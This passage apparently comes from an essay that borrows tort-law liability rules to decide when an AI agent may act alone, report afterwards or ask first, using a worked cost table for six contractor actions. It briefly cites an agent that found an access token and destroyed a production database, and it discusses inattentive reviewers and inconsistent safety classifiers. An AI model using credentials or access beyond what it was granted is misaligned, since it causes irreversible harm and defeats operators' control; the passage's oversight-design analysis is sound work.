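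The control engineer catches 90% of errors, and other reviewers catch 50%. A notice lets someone reduce the harm afterwards by 90% for an edit, 40% for an email (by sending a correction) and 30% for an access change. It comes too late to reduce the harm from the other three actions.

| Action | Run | Run and report | Ask first | Best tier | Who should pay for the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
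| Web page | $0.02 | $0.22 | $1.11 | Run | The operator, if negligent |
| Document | $1.00 | $0.30 | $1.60 | Run and report | The operator, if negligent |
| Email | $1.00 | $0.80 | $1.70 | Run and report | The operator, if negligent |
| Payment | $10.00 | $10.20 | $8.00 | Ask first | The operator, which loses its own money |
| Access rights | $200 | $140 | $115 | Ask first | The operator, even if careful |
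| Substation | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,600 | Ask first | The operator, even if careful |

"Never" would be the best tier for an action worth less than its lowest cost under the other tiers. Having an agent switch the equipment instead of sending a technician is worth $2,000 to the firm and $200 to households. This produces a net gain of $600 with approval, but a net loss of $2,800 without it. Each of the other actions in the table is assumed to be worth more than it costs.

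The last column depends on different facts. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the contractor still owes the supplier and so bears the loss under any liability rule. The remaining harm is $4,000 a year for web pages and $1,000 a year for documents, too little to justify departing from negligence, the default rule.

Emails cause $6,000 of harm a year and give recipients $30,000 of benefit. Under strict liability, the firm would pay for the harm but receive nothing for the benefit, so it would send too few emails.

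Even after review, changes to access rights do $50,000 of harm a year, and outsiders gain nothing from them. The harm falls on households that never chose this contractor. Simons reports that the Third Restatement makes a similar distinction for air crashes. Some states make an airline strictly liable to people on the ground, but injured passengers, who chose to fly, have to prove negligence.

Switching is a closer case. After approval, each operation causes outsiders $500 of expected harm and brings them $200 of benefit. On Shavell's comparison, strict liability is better than negligence when the outside benefit is less than half the harm, which is $250 in this case. If households gained $300 from each operation, negligence would be better, unless the state paid the contractor a subsidy equal to the benefit.

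American courts would probably decide both of these cases differently. Negligence law often does not cover purely financial loss, so households might recover nothing for a leak. Switching would probably fall under negligence because supplying electricity is in common usage. The action with by far the largest expected harm in this example would then fall under the same liability rule as a routine email. Simons finds the common-usage exemption hard to defend, and argues that if the real reason for it is that households benefit from the supply, that benefit should be the stated rationale.

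The tiers in the table mostly match schemes that grade actions by how easy they are to undo, except for email. Waghmare and Sufi would never let an agent send content to outsiders on its own, since nobody can recall a disclosure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of financial agents into twelve classes and calls external messages "hard to reverse". The table puts email in a lower tier because the usual mistake is small, even though nobody can undo it.

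That holds only for ordinary emails. In the earlier disclosure example, a document sent outside the firm caused $200 of expected harm before review, so an email with customer records attached belongs under "ask first". *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which studies agents built on small language models, likewise assigns a risk tier to each tool call based on its details, not to the tool itself. Drafting an email is in one of its lower tiers, and sending it to an outsider is in a higher one.

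### Changing one fact at a time

If the bank lets the firm recall a payment within 24 hours, an employee can make the same $1 check the morning after the agent pays. The total cost is $6, with $1 for the check and $5 for the errors it misses, and the supplier does not have to wait. Payments move from "ask first" to "run and report", and the other five actions stay where they are. Hsu and colleagues make a similar distinction between a trade that a firm can still cancel and a transfer of funds that it cannot. The change depends on the bank returning the money. If fraudsters have already emptied the account in half of the cases the employee catches, the cost rises to $8.50 and "ask first" is better again.

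If the firm makes ten times as many payments, the harm and the cost of checking both rise tenfold, so the comparison between tiers stays the same. Email is different if one check can cover many messages. Suppose most harmful emails result from a shared mistake, such as a wrong price in a standard text. An employee could approve the day's texts and recipients before anything is sent, which would cost $50 a day, including the delay, and halve the harm. At 40 emails a day, the harm left after corrections is $24, so the check would save only $12. At 400 a day, it would save $120, so email moves from "run and report" to "ask first", with one approval for the whole day's mailing.

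**An insured operator.** Insurance changes which tier the firm would choose for switching, but not which tier is best. Without insurance, the firm can lose only its $5 million, so letting the agent run costs $500 per operation in expected damages. Asking first costs $1,150, of which $1,100 is for the engineer and the delay. The firm would therefore let the agent run unless the electricity company or a regulator insisted on approval. If the firm had cover for the full $50 million and the insurer could see which tier it used, letting the agent run would cost the firm $5,000 per operation and asking first would cost $1,600. The firm would then ask first voluntarily, and would still gain $400 from using the agent.

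Good evidence from another industry suggests that insurance can work this way. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms improved their environmental outcomes substantially and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. An insurer of AI agents would have much less history on which to base premiums.

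**Inattentive reviewers.** In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the contractor's reviewers were no better, all three actions under "ask first" would leave that tier, each for a different one:

- Payments would move to "run", which costs $10, because asking first would cost $11.64.
- Access changes would move to "run and report", at $140 instead of $188.
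- Switching would move to "never", because even with approval it would cost $5,420 and be worth only $2,200.

The agent is worth using there only if the control engineer catches at least 78% of switching errors. Hsu and colleagues would judge approval by the log instead of the settings, so they would classify the agent as more autonomous if reviewers approve by reflex, even if its software formally requires consent.

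### Four premises

The argument from law to action tiers has four premises:

1. The legal criteria track what reduces harm.
2. Agent actions have the same features as the activities that the criteria were made for.
3. Someone can assess those features beforehand at tolerable cost.
4. Legal responses have counterparts in agent systems.

An operator could reject any of these and still find the tiers useful, but would then need some other reason to trust them.

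### Inconsistent results in court

Courts have split over activities such as fireworks and crop dusting. These splits count against the claim that the criteria are a reliable guide to reducing harm. If they were, judges who agree about what happened should reach the same result more often.

The best reply is that judges usually had to weigh the factors without numbers. It is unclear whether care reduces a risk "enough" until someone estimates the accident rate and the cost of further precautions. Two engineers may disagree about whether switching fails once in 10,000 operations or once in 20,000, but they can look for records. Their disagreement also doesn't affect the tier, because "ask first" is best for any failure rate between about 1 in 41,000 and 1 in 4,500.

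This reply works for residual risk, volume and ability to pay, because an operator can quantify each. It does not work for the common-usage condition, which would treat switching more leniently because electricity is so widely used. The calculation does not depend on how many other firms do the same thing, so an operator should leave that condition out when setting tiers.

### An agent that classifies its own action

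Agent actions resemble the activities in the legal cases in the ways that matter most. Each has some chance of going wrong, a possible loss of some size, and people who would bear it. But a mining company submits its blasting design to an official who did not write it, and that official judges the danger. When an agent runs a short program a second after writing it, often only a model can read the program in time, and that may be the same model that wrote the program and any mistakes in it.

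For most of the six actions, the system that carries out the action can identify it, as in the earlier case of the live database, so the operator does not need the agent's opinion. That system should apply the rule to every agent because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, several agents can together do what none of them may do alone.

Where someone has to interpret the action, the operator can let the agent raise its own tier but never lower it. At worst, a mistake by the agent then leads to an unnecessary question. Some evidence suggests that agents can do this usefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that about 11% of its stops were to ask for approval or confirmation. Anthropic also notes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, so these figures show only that it asks more when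 the work is harder.

The operator can also use a separate model as a classifier, but that model can be inconsistent too. Cursor, whose coding product PocketOS was using when it lost its database, tests its classifier on the same case repeatedly. If the classifier allows a case six times and blocks it four times, Cursor usually concludes that the classifier's instructions were too vague.

An operator could use the same method on live actions, running the classifier three times and asking a person unless all three runs allow the action. If the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action 40% of the time, and the runs are independent, all three would allow it 6.4% of the time. Repetition does not catch errors that the classifier makes every time, so the operator still needs to limit what the agent can reach.

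### Judging before the harm

A court decides after an accident, when it knows what went wrong and both sides have looked for evidence. The contractor is at a disadvantage because it has to set its tiers beforehand, with nobody at the meeting to represent the households whose records might leak. Ramakrishnan notes that injured people's lawyers have probably done much to uncover dangerous products, for example in car recalls, but a firm configuring an agent faces no such opponent.

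But knowing the outcome also distorts judgment. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should hire someone to tend a bridge during the winter. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of those who decided beforehand said yes, compared with 56.9% of those who learned that an accident had followed. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found, in an experiment with a criminal case, that professional judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often. An operator who sets tiers in advance avoids this error.

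An accident can also be evidence about the risk. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have failed to consider this systematically. Suppose the contractor thinks it equally likely that access changes go wrong once in 1,000 times or once in 10,000. If one of the first hundred goes wrong, the probability that the higher rate is correct rises from 50% to about 90%. The contractor lacks this evidence when it first sets its tiers, so it should revise them after a mistake or a near miss.

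Assessing actions beforehand looks affordable. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use to reach files, databases and other services. If each classification cost $25, the whole list would cost $13,400, and many operators could share the list. The accuracy of the ratings is less certain. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with help from an AI system, agreed with 75, and usually chose a higher class for the rest. Because the AI system proposed most of Sufi's ratings, this result does not measure how often independent experts would agree.

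The same action can also be easy to undo on one system and impossible on another. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. An operator can therefore use a shared list as a starting point, but has to test the important cases on its own systems.

Rough estimates are often good enough. In the example, email belongs under "run and report" as long as its expected harm is between 50 cents and $10 a message, so the contractor's estimate of $1 could be ten times too low without making the tier wrong. The payment tier is more sensitive to error, because asking first stops being worthwhile if the expected harm is below $6 instead of $10. The contractor should therefore spend more time on the payment figures than the email figures.

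### Compensation and permission

Legal bans also have a close counterpart in agent systems. An operator can ban an action by withholding the credentials it needs, which can be more effective than a legal ban. People can drive without a licence, but an agent without payment credentials cannot pay anyone unless it finds somebody else's, as the PocketOS agent found an access token.

Damages have no such counterpart, since they can influence only the people behind the agent. Kolt doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

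The fairness reasons for strict liability concern compensation. Simons writes that an activity's one-sided risk is a reason to compensate the people it harms, but not necessarily a reason to change the risk. If courts call blasting abnormally dangerous mainly because it is unfair to leave the neighbours with the loss, that is not a reason to require approval for each blast.

The six-action example avoids this mistake because it bases the tiers only on harm, employees' time and delay. The fact that households never chose the contractor affects only who pays. But this reply narrows the analogy, because the tests for abnormally dangerous activities, apart from residual risk, then contribute little to the tiers. The reasons for restricting an activity in advance, such as an operator's inability to pay, contribute more, and they come from the economics of regulation.

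Fairness can still matter to permission when money cannot compensate for the harm, as when a switching error kills someone. The people at risk then have a reason to want a say before the agent acts. Thousands of households cannot vote on each switching operation, so the closest practical substitute may be an engineer with the authority to refuse who works for someone other than the contractor.
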